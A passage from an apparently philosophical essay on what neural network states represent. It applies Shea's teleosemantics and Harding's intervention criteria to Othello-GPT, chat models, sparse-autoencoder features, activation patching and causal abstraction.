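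Shea also offers a fallible test. Imagine strengthening or weakening one of a state's correlations while everything else stays fixed. The correlation whose changes make the most difference to success is a good candidate for content. The test gives no verdict on the sorting network's hidden units, because mistaking one object for another in the same category does no harm. (The theory has a second branch, for states that represent by sharing a structure with their subject, as maps do; this matters more for language models and the world.)

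### The Othello experiments

Othello-GPT is a good case for this theory because we know exactly what its training rewarded. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on 20 million random legal games. Each game was only a list of the squares the players had chosen, and the network had to predict the next one. On new games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not memorised the games, they trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves, and it made illegal choices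 0.02% of the time.

The probes that recovered the board with an error rate of 1.7% were nonlinear, with a hidden layer between the activations and the output. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26%. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20% on the trained network and about 27% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network encoded the board nonlinearly.

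They then edited the code. If $p(x)$ is the board that a probe reads from an activation $x$, and $B'$ is the same board with one disc changed, each step of the edit was

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

The researchers used gradient descent to edit an activation instead of a weight. Later layers also drew on unedited information, so the researchers repeated the edit through the remaining layers. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the new board with the network's top $N$ choices and counted every wrong or missing move as an error.

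*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were about 75% accurate. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was, they reached 99.6%, slightly better than the 98.7% of nonlinear probes for colour. Adding a fixed vector at each layer was now enough to make an edit.

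| Edit | Errors if the network ignored the edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that legal play cannot reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Empty an occupied square (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc's owner in the second half of a game (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |

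The labels mattered so much because a linear probe can add features but not multiply them together. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $t$ be $+1$ on black's turns and $-1$ on white's. A disc belongs to the player whose turn it is when $m = ct$ equals $+1$. If the network encodes $m$, recovering the colour means computing the product $c = mt$. A linear probe can still tell which squares are empty. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised all of them and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time, close to what both teams measured with linear probes for colour.

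Larger models have since learned Othello too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, the largest with seven billion parameters. With enough random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but they failed in 2.8% to 6.2% of attempts to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard also learned linear maps from one model's activations to another's. Even without examples of matching positions, the mapped activations had similarities of 73% to 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence for a board representation than probes had given.

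I find this part less convincing. For these comparisons, Yuan and Søgaard used models trained on only 20,000 games, and such models still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time on random games. They can't all have been computing the board correctly, so the similarity must partly reflect something else. Even perfect similarity wouldn't show whether a shared state stands for "black" or for "mine".

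### What the squares represent

To apply varitel semantics, we first need a task function. The players in the training games chose at random among the legal moves. If there are $n$ legal moves, all equally likely, and the network gives them probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_n$, its expected loss is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i,$$

which is lowest when every $q_i$ equals $1/n$. Training therefore stabilised one quite specific outcome, which is giving probability to legal moves and to nothing else. The network produces this outcome for a huge variety of games, including games with an opening it never met in training. The requirement of varied external conditions is harder to apply, because the network doesn't act on anything. The best we can say is that the positions vary and its predictions suit each of them.

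Now take the direction that probes associate with "mine" on the square E6. It carries information about several conditions:

- The disc on E6 belongs to the player whose turn it is.
- The disc on E6 is black.
- The list of moves so far has a certain complicated pattern.
- Certain moves are now legal.

Who owns the disc directly affects which moves are legal, because the rule for trapping discs refers only to a player's own discs and the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which found the same code even in a single-layer network, gives this as the reason "mine" and "yours" are the more natural labels. The disc's colour helps determine the legal moves only in combination with whose turn it is. The direction makes a black disc more likely on black's turns and less likely on white's, and the two effects roughly cancel over a whole game. If the direction were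 forced to track black perfectly, as in Shea's test, the network would get the disc's ownership backwards on all of white's turns.

The pattern in the list of moves is harder to rule out as the content, because the list determines the board in every real game. But such a pattern explains the network's legal predictions only through the disc positions those moves produce. The edits to unreachable boards also support the view that the content is the board, because no legal list of moves leads to those positions and the network still predicted moves that were legal on them.

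The disc on E6 affects the legality of several moves, each in combination with other discs. Legality is a better content for states in later layers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. If that is how the network works, we should give the two steps different contents, as with the sorting network.

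So on this theory the direction represents that the disc on E6 belongs to the player whose turn it is. We have reason to prefer "mine" because of the rules of the game and the training loss, not because a linear probe can read it. That reason does not depend on our choice of probe, which matters because Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers may project their own preconceptions onto a network, and that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

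Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, and that this became more common towards the end. As the board fills up, any given empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the states for the squares still changed the network's moves at this stage, so it seems to use both methods. If so, those states explain only part of its success.

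The other complication is that the network may not need the whole board. Two boards can allow the same moves, and the training loss does not penalise a network for confusing them at that point in the game. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether Othello models treat such boards alike when they extrapolate to new problems. They often did, which suggests that they had recovered just enough of the board to work out the legal moves. The probes' high scores are compatible with this. If a probe is right about 99.6% of squares and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only $0.996^{64} \approx 77\%$ of the time, whereas the network's top choice is illegal about once in 10,000 moves. Some of the mistakes must be the probe's rather than the network's, and mistakes probably cluster late in the game, but the gap suggests that many errors about squares are harmless.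 A harmless error can still be a misrepresentation, because the state's content depends on what usually explains success. If the network never distinguished two boards, however, we would have no reason to say that it represented one and not the other.

A different task could change these answers. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 games by human players, most of whom were presumably trying to win. They measured how much editing each square changed each network's top choice. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal, while many more squares mattered in the network trained on human games. A legal move that loses the game is a success for the random-game network but usually a failure for the human-game network, since experts rarely play such moves. Some of the human-game network's states might represent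 that a disc is safe from recapture, which doesn't affect whether a move is legal.

### Three tasks for a chat model

We can describe a chat model as predicting tokens, satisfying raters or answering questions. Suppose one of its states is active whenever it is about to cite a book. For predicting tokens, the state was useful when a citation came next, so its content could be "a citation comes next". For satisfying raters, it was useful when a citation made the answer look well supported, so its content could be "a citation would convince this reader". For answering questions, it is useful when a relevant book exists, so its content could be "there is a book about this". If the model invents a plausible title, the state is wrong on the last reading but may be right on the other two.

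Shea's definitions restrict which task we can choose. Pre-training stabilised token prediction, but in a conversation there is no existing text for a prediction to match, because whichever token the system picks becomes the next one. A system can keep a task function that it can no longer perform, but we can't use token prediction to explain why some replies succeed and others fail. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment in which Templeton and colleagues (2024) amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum. Asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. We can explain this false answer by saying that the feature misrepresented what the conversation was about, but we can't call it a false prediction, because there was no text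 for it to match.

Training on people's rankings of responses stabilised the outcome of satisfying raters, but it is less clear whether it also stabilised correct answers. When a macaque reaches for a grape, Shea counts getting the grape as a stabilised function but not moving the arm, because only the grape contributes directly. If a correct answer is likewise only a means to a high rating, it would not count either. But Shea accepts two task functions for people who earn money by reporting how many objects they have just seen, a specific one of reporting the number and a more general one of getting money.

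The second comparison seems to fit chat models better where ratings depended on correctness, as they would for sums that raters could check. When raters didn't look up a citation, an invented title would have earned the same rating as a real one, so the feedback gives us no reason to say that training stabilised correctness in particular. The same model could therefore have the task of being right about arithmetic but only the task of being convincing about books.

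Developers also intend their models to answer questions, and Shea's definition lets intentional design replace stabilisation if the system produces the outcome robustly. Someone could use a glow worm as a light-sensitive switch for the heating, which would give it a task unrelated to its evolution. Such tasks depend on people's thoughts, as deployment functions do, so Shea sets them aside when explaining where content ultimately comes from. If a system's tasks conflict, he accepts all of them, but expects content to explain less than it does when evolution has favoured an outcome, learning has reinforced it and it helps the organism survive.

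### Stipulated and stabilised tasks

Researchers often choose the task when they write a benchmark or label the data for a probe. With the first Othello probes, they in effect gave the network the task of reporting colours. By that standard, the direction for "mine" is useless, since it matches "black" on only about half of the turns. By the standard set in training, it is right more than 99% of the time, although the network is the same in both assessments.

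A stipulated task is enough for many purposes. Researchers can use one to compare two models, measure how much of the information needed for the task a layer makes available, or find out whether an edit improves a score. A stipulated task is also all a company needs to check whether a chatbot invents citations. But it doesn't let the company infer that the chatbot contains a state with the function of tracking real books, or that such a state malfunctioned. Stipulating that Othello-GPT's task is to choose illegal moves would not give its states new contents.

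If training stabilised the task, we can say that a state is there because of what it contributed to the task, and that failures occur because the state misrepresents something. To support these claims, we also need to know which outcome the feedback favoured, whether the system produces that outcome robustly, and whether it uses the information in the state to do so. Intervention tests like those of the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, described in the next section, address the last question.

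We also have to describe the outcome informatively. Shea rejects "something that promotes fitness" as the content of the frog's state because it only restates that the state was useful. "Whatever lowers the loss" would fail for the same reason, and "predicting the next token" is too general to distinguish the parts of a large model. For Othello-GPT we could replace it with something more specific because we know how the games were generated. To do the same for a chat model, we would need to know what its raters rewarded, and on which questions they could tell a true answer from a convincing false one.

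## Testing by intervention whether information is used

After assigning a network a task, we still need to find out whether a particular state helps to perform it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding takes three conditions on representation that many philosophers accept and turns each into an experiment on a language model. Harding wants defenders of different theories of content, including both producer and consumer versions of teleosemantics, to be able to build on these conditions, which are not a new theory of content.

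### Harding's three criteria

Harding treats a task as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. We then cut the network at some layer. Everything before the cut is the *encoder*, which turns an input $s$ into an activation vector $h(s)$. Everything after it is the *decoder*, which turns $h(s)$ into an output. Let $Z$ be a property of the inputs, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The vectors represent $Z$ if they meet three criteria:

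- Information: the vectors carry information about $Z$.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: a vector can be wrong about $Z$ for a particular input.

The vehicle here is the whole pattern of vectors that the task's inputs produce. We can't learn anything about $Z$ from a single vector without a way to decode it, and the decoding depends on how the vectors vary.

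An ordinary probe is enough to test for information. If $L$ is the average cross-entropy loss of a probe on inputs not used to train it, then in expectation

$$I(Z;h) \geq H(Z) - L.$$

For example, if half the subjects are plural, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the vectors carry at least 0.9 bits about whether the subject is plural.

Use is harder to test because we know every multiplication the decoder performs, but not which of them amount to reading the subject's number. Harding therefore lets probes stand in for the decoder. A probe is a plausible stand-in if it is accurate and reads the vector in a way that the decoder could. Harding suggests that it should usually be linear and no larger than its accuracy requires. Researchers can also rule out probes flexible enough to memorise by shuffling the labels and rejecting any type of probe that can still learn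 them.

The table lists what an edit $a$, which replaces $h$ with $a(h)$, has to do. Here $g_Z$ is any successful, plausible probe for $Z$, $g_Y$ is any such probe for another property $Y$, and $D(p \,\|\, q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probability distributions $p$ and $q$ are the same and is larger the more they differ.

| Condition | What the edit does | Formal requirement |
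|---|---|---|
| Ablate | Makes every probe for $Z$ less certain | $H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h))$ |
| Control | Leaves every probe for $Y$ almost unchanged | $D(g_Y(h) \,\Vert\, g_Y(a(h))) \approx 0$ |
| Modify | Moves every probe for $Z$ towards a chosen answer $q$ | $D(q \,\Vert\, g_Z(a(h))) < D(q \,\Vert\, g_Z(h))$ |
| Correct | The same, with the true answer as $q$ | As for modify, with $q = p_Z(s)$ |

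An *ablate intervention* must satisfy the ablate condition for $Z$ and the control condition for every other property. Modify and correct interventions must also satisfy the control condition. On a given input, the system uses its information about $Z$ if an ablate intervention makes the output worse "in an expected way".

### "Is", "are" and "was"

That last clause is needed because an edit can damage an output for reasons other than the loss of the information it targets. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If we ablate grammatical number and the split becomes 50 to 50, the model no longer favors the form the subject requires, as we would expect if it had been using the information we removed.

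Suppose instead that after the edit the model writes "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%. If the passage called for the present tense, this output is also worse. But the model favors the singular as strongly as before, so the result doesn't support the claim that it was using the number information we removed. Harding would suspect that the edit had failed the control condition and disturbed the information about tense. We can also check the edit on inputs where number is irrelevant. If ablating number changes whether the model writes "slept" or "ate", the edit has probably affected something else.

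Iterative null-space projection, a popular method, can lead to this kind of mistake. It trains a linear probe for a property, deletes the part of the activation that the probe reads, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. Lasri and colleagues used it in the verb agreement experiment described at the start. Harding objects that the deletion can also remove what other probes read.

In a two-dimensional example, the number probe's score is $h_1$ and the tense probe's score is $0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$. Positive scores mean "singular" and "present" respectively, and $\sigma$ converts each score into a probability.

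| Activation | Probability of singular | Probability of present |
|---|---|---|
| Original, $(2, -1)$ | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| After projection, $(0, -1)$ | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| After a controlled edit, $(0, 0.5)$ | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Projection removes the information about number, but it also changes the tense probe's output from present to past. The controlled edit removes the same information and adjusts the other dimension to compensate for this side effect. Some overlap between properties is unavoidable when a network encodes more properties than it has dimensions.

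Harding adds that projection may not even satisfy the ablate condition, because nonlinear probes can sometimes recover the property afterwards. Projection still gives rough evidence about whether the model uses the property. In Lasri and colleagues' result, the damage to agreement could have come from losing information about grammatical number or from losing something else encoded nearby.

### Correcting a misread word

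To test for misrepresentation, we need a mistake to correct. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, has learned to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. It misclassifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb.

The true answer is "noun", with probability 1, so a probe that gives "noun" a probability of $r$ diverges from the truth by $-\log_2 r$ bits. Suppose the probes at some layer give "noun" a probability of 0.1, a divergence of 3.3 bits. A correct intervention might raise the probability to 0.8, reducing the divergence to 0.3 bits, while leaving the probes' outputs for the other words and for tense almost unchanged. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, we have evidence that the original vector misrepresented "waltzes" and that this contributed to the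 wrong verdict. If the verdict doesn't change, the error may have had another cause, or later layers may have obtained the part of speech from somewhere else.

An edit that made BERT classify any sentence as grammatical would pass this test too. We can guard against that by applying similar edits to ungrammatical sentences whose words BERT encodes correctly. BERT should still classify those sentences as ungrammatical.

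Ordinary patching is a poor way to find out what would have happened if a component had represented its input correctly. As Harding points out, we learn only what would have happened if the component had been in the state that another input produces. For example, we could copy the activation from a sentence in which BERT treats "waltzes" as a noun, but we would have to assume that this activation represents the word correctly and represents everything else as the original activation does.

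A modify intervention is useful when there is no error to correct. Harding imagines that GPT-3 reads "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and says that the patient was unwell, but says that the doctor was when "he" replaces "she". Perhaps it represents the doctor as male. If so, pushing the probes for the doctor's gender towards "female" should make it more likely to say that the doctor was unwell when it reads the sentence with "she".

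### Approximating "every probe" and "every other property"

No experiment can check every plausible probe, so Harding proposes training several and treating them as a sample. Another option is to switch off random parts of the activation during training, which makes the probe more likely to find every place where the information occurs.

The control condition is more demanding. Researchers can start with the properties that appear in rival explanations of the behaviour, since probes are cheap to train. They can keep the edit small, and compare its side effects with those of random edits of the same size. They can also look for inputs on which two usually correlated properties come apart. Harding's own suggestion is to build the condition into the edit, by using gradient descent on $h'$ to minimise

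$$L_{CE}(p_Z, g_Z(h')) + \sum_{Y \neq Z} \lambda_Y L_{CE}(g_Y(h), g_Y(h')),$$

where $h'$ is the edited vector and $\lambda_Y$ sets how much weight we give to preserving $Y$. The first Othello experiments already did something similar, because their target was a whole board on which only one disc had changed.

However, researchers can control only for properties they have thought of. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Part of their argument is that an idealised space of internal states has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions. Some possible properties therefore have no description, but whether trained networks use any of them is, as they accept, an empirical question. If networks do, an edit aimed at number could disturb one of these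 properties without any probe detecting it.

Some properties may also be impossible to separate. If every edit that changes the output of the probes for $Z$ also changes the output of the probes for $Y$, Harding allows that there may be no fact about whether the vectors represent $Z$ or $Y$.

Edits to early layers, far from the output, raise a different problem. Backup mechanisms may hide an edit's effect, or an unusual activation may become more unusual with each layer. Harding suggests measuring the edit's effect on the prediction that each later layer would make if it were the last.

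### Features that correlate but barely matter

Researchers often choose sparse-autoencoder features by how closely their activity follows a behaviour, and then steer or delete them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how well the features' scores predict the effects of these edits. Given the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Deleting the feature that a statistical ranking put first barely changed this. Deleting the 23rd feature raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large, so the 23rd feature had been lowering the probability of "Turkish".

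Guo and colleagues picked this example after their main analysis, but the overall results were similar. For features from four models, they compared the slope of a linear probe, which implies how much the output should change with the feature's activity, with the immediate effect of steering along the feature. Steering typically had only 2.8% to 4.6% of the effect the probe implied. When they deleted single features, the probe correctly predicted the direction of the change in 17% to 35% of cases. A prediction from the gradient, similar to the formula used earlier to test whether a direction lowered the loss, was correct in 91% to 97%.

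The probe erred in both directions. In three of the models, its results implied little or no effect for about a third of the selected features, although deleting them did have an effect. Nearly all of these features were active only at earlier words, and the probe read only the last word.

Better statistics would not solve the problem. Suppose that two units always have the same value, $h_1 = h_2$, and that the output copies $h_2$. A probe on $h_1$ predicts the output perfectly, but changing $h_1$ alone does not affect the output. If the output had copied $h_1$ instead, every observation would have been the same, but changing $h_1$ would have changed the output. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that unless we restrict what the later layers could be computing, ordinary activations and outputs cannot determine the effect of an edit that moves outside the range in which those activations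 vary. In their experiments, almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed range, though they had at most eleven prompts for each comparison.

Even perfect recovery of a feature doesn't show that the network uses it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an autoencoder trained on a toy model found directions that matched the true features with a precision of 1.00, but this result was still only correlational. The paper also shows that steering along a correctly matched direction can have no measured effect. The matching ignores sign, and in one check, steering the wrong way pushed an output below zero, where a ReLU clipped it, so the measured effect was exactly zero.

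A weak effect on one answer also doesn't show that the model never uses a feature. The top-ranked feature for "Turkish" might still matter when the model translates a menu. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering can affect prompts differently, sometimes in the opposite way from what was intended. Anyone who claims that a model uses a feature should therefore specify the task and the inputs.

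### Effects through dormant pathways

A large effect can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can change the output by opening a route that the network doesn't normally use. Patching along a unit direction $v$, from input A into input B, gives

$$h' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. It turns $x$ into $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. Only $h_3$ carries the number to the output. The unit $h_1$ also varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ is always zero, although changing it would change the output.

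Suppose we patch the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$. The activation changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output changes from 1 to 5, as if we had replaced the signal. The direction correlates with $x$ because it includes the disconnected unit $h_1$, and patching it changes the output because it also includes the dormant unit $h_2$.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". To do this, the model keeps track of which name came first. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it has a desired effect, and found directions that seemed to carry this information in two places. One was a block of units in a middle layer, which earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the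 task. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Part of each direction had no immediate effect on what came next, so they also patched the directions with that part removed.

| What they patched | Preference for the right name removed | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
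| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the first column, 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name on average. The direction in the block removed nearly half the preference, although replacing the whole block did not. Without the disconnected part, the direction in the block lost most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the direction in the residual stream carries the information in the model's normal processing and the direction in the block does not.

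Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They showed that the good direction in the toy network would also fail the test. If we remove the disconnected part of the $h_3$ direction, only a fifth of its effect remains, and the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5. They also said that switching 4% of answers amounts to finding nothing, since GPT-2 gets over 90% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components may contribute to the same task, so a consistent shift of about half the preference can matter even if it rarely changes the answer.

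Wu and colleagues are right that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test in general. But the comparison with the whole block doesn't depend on that test, and neither side thinks that the block normally carries the order of the names.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turned the comparison with the whole state into a general check. If we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest has an opposing effect. Training that rewards larger effects favors such parts. In one small model, they patched the last state before the output, where replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. Patching along a direction trained with the usual objective had three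 times that effect. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of patching the whole state removed most of the excess.

This check would catch the direction in GPT-2's block, but not the one in the toy network, where patching the whole state, the $h_3$ direction or the misleading direction changes the output by 4 in each case. The misleading patch creates an activation that no input produces, but so does patching $h_3$ alone, which gives $(1, 0, 5)$, so this doesn't distinguish the two directions. Makelov and colleagues admit that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since it depends on which coordinates we use. In a real model, though, swapping the directions' roles would mean mixing activations from different components.

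The distinction matters to a selectionist because a route that is inactive on every training example never lowered the loss, so training cannot have kept it for the effect it has when an experimenter activates it. Patching shows what later layers *can* do with a state, but a claim about function also needs evidence that the route was active when the network succeeded.

### Mapping any network to any algorithm

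Explanations of behaviour usually involve several states working together. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use *causal abstraction* to say when a network carries out a proposed algorithm. One of their examples is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm works out whether the first pair matches ($B_1$), whether the second pair matches ($B_2$), and then whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree.

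A network implements this algorithm if we can map its states to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on corresponding items have corresponding effects. Let $\tau$ translate the network's states into values of the variables, and let $\omega$ translate interventions $i$ on the network $N$ into interventions on the algorithm $A$. Then

$$\tau(\text{Run}(N_i)) = \text{Run}(A_{\omega(i)}).$$

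In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero only when the first pair matches, so together they play the role of $B_1$. If both pairs match, the answer is yes. If we then replace the values of those two units with their values from a run in which the first pair differed, the answer should become no. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts.

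Trained networks are rarely so tidy, so researchers first rotate the activations and then look for the variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any map is allowed, not just a rotation, then under fairly weak assumptions every network that gives an algorithm's answers counts as implementing that algorithm. Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, a powerful enough map can identify the input and compute the values of any algorithm's variables. If every possible answer has some activation that leads to it, the map can also find an activation to put back after an intervention. The map then performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

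The problem also arises in experiments. Sutter and colleagues took language models with random weights, which could not do the task with Mary and John, and found nonlinear maps that reached 100% interchange accuracy. Requiring linear maps would prevent this result, but there is growing evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in the maps.

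Geiger and colleagues accept that an unrestricted translation can show implementation in a minimal sense, because we can learn from it how to control the network, but they deny that every such implementation explains much. They describe a circuit that computes $B_1$, but computes and outputs the final answer directly from all four objects. None of its parts computes $B_2$, but we can recover $B_2$ by checking whether $B_1$ and the answer agree. So there is a translation on which the circuit implements the original algorithm, even though the circuit's $B_1$ has no effect on the output. To imitate a change to the algorithm's $B_1$, we would have to rewire the part of the circuit that computes the answer.

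They judge an explanation by whether it predicts new behaviour. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing the relations within each pair, we expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle variants of a task. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and the variants change the currency. We have no reason to expect a translation to predict new behaviour if it has little to do with how the network works.

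This is a good reply, but it changes what counts as evidence. High accuracy on the swaps used to find the variables is no longer enough. Researchers also have to show that the same variables work on inputs unlike the ones in those swaps. The complexity of the map matters too. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy, which suggests that training had put some of the structure into the network.

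### What the stipulated task leaves open

Geiger and colleagues apply Harding's criteria to the variable $B_2$. It carries information about whether the second pair matches, the algorithm uses this information, and the variable can be wrong if we set it to "different" when the two objects are the same. For a trained network, the third criterion raises the disjunction problem again. A network might follow the algorithm except that it treats one particular pair of different faces as matching. We can say that it misrepresents those faces, or we can propose a second algorithm whose variable means "the same, or this particular pair". The second algorithm fits the network perfectly, so under it the network makes no error. Geiger and colleagues suggest preferring the first algorithm if it is simpler, or if a larger system treats the response as a mistake and tends to correct it, but neither reason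 comes from the results of the interventions.

Harding settles such cases by stipulating the task, whereas Shea would ask which outcomes training had stabilised. In the earlier example, an image generator paints a mane on a cow at night. If we score its pictures by how closely they resemble the originals, then editing the state so that the probes change from "horse" to "no horse" should remove the mane and improve the score, so the state misrepresented the cow. If we score the pictures by how much they look like horses, the same edit lowers the score, and we no longer have evidence of misrepresentation. If we label the inputs "horse or cow at night" from the beginning, the probes are already right.

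Harding acknowledges that the criteria do little to explain what makes a content determinate, and leaves that to a fuller theory of representation. A state could pass the causal tests before anyone had proposed a content for it. An experiment can locate a state and establish its effects, but Pierucci and colleagues treat saying which distinction the state represents as a separate task.

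## Errors, ambiguous contents and faulty measurements

Suppose a researcher has labelled a feature "horse", and it fires at a picture of a cow. The network has misrepresented something only if it represented the cow as a horse. The feature could instead represent something broader, such as large grazing animals, in which case the representation is correct and the label is wrong. Or the method that found the feature may have picked out the wrong direction, one that the network never uses.

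### Telling a mistake from a wrong label or a wrong direction

Editing the generator's internal state can help distinguish these explanations. If the generator has misrepresented the cow as a horse, pushing its state towards "no horse" should improve the picture, as we saw with Harding's correct intervention. If the feature represents large grazing animals, the same edit removes accurate information, so the picture should get worse. If the generator does not use this direction, the edit should have little effect or disturb several unrelated things.

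We can also look at what the generator does without an edit. If the feature leads only to long legs and a mouthful of grass, and never to a mane, "large grazing animal" describes it better.

Researchers can check whether the method is at fault by repeating the search with another random seed, another kind of autoencoder or a probe trained on labelled examples. If all of these find a direction that fires at the cow, the firing probably comes from the network and not the method. But this check can't distinguish a mistake by the network from a wrong label for the direction, because the same state would recur in either case.

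| Test | If the network made a mistake | If the label is too narrow | If the direction is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the state towards "no horse" | The picture improves | The picture gets worse | Little changes, or unrelated things do |
| Look at what the feature leads to | Things that suit only horses | Things that suit horses and cows | Nothing consistent |
| Repeat the search with other seeds and methods | A similar feature fires at the cow | A similar feature fires at the cow | No similar feature appears, or it ignores the cow |

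Real results will often be less clear. For example, later layers might correct a mistake before it reaches the picture, so the edit would change nothing even though the feature was wrong.

### Absorption and splitting

An autoencoder can make a network look mistaken when it is not. Suppose horses add a direction $a$ to a network's activations and Shetland ponies add $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and have length 1. A dictionary with the entries $a$ and $b$ reconstructs a pony using both entries, each at strength 1. A dictionary with the entries $a$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs it using only the second entry, at strength $\sqrt{2}$. Both dictionaries reconstruct every animal perfectly, but the total activity for a pony is 2 with the first and about 1.41 with the second. Training penalises activity, so it favours the second dictionary, in which the "horse" entry $a$ is inactive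 for ponies.

Researchers call this *feature absorption*. A probe that reads $a \cdot h$ would give 1 for both animals, so the failure to mark ponies as horses comes from the autoencoder. Someone who saw only the dictionary might instead conclude that the network does not recognise ponies as horses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that training an autoencoder on more data did not reliably reduce absorption. Autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often showed less of it than ones trained on 500 million.

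A larger dictionary may also replace one "horse" entry with separate entries for racehorses, carthorses and horses in paintings, which is called *feature splitting*. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers have no principled way to choose between the coarse and the fine dictionary, and that this seems alarming mainly to people who assume a network has one correct decomposition. Biologists, for example, study both organs and the cells that make them up without asking which are the real parts.

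Splitting threatens claims about content less than absorption does. If a carthorse activates the "racehorse" entry, the network may correctly represent the animal as a horse but misrepresent which kind it is, a mistake people can also make. Whether the network represents the kind at all depends on whether later layers treat racehorses and carthorses differently.

### Features that do not recur

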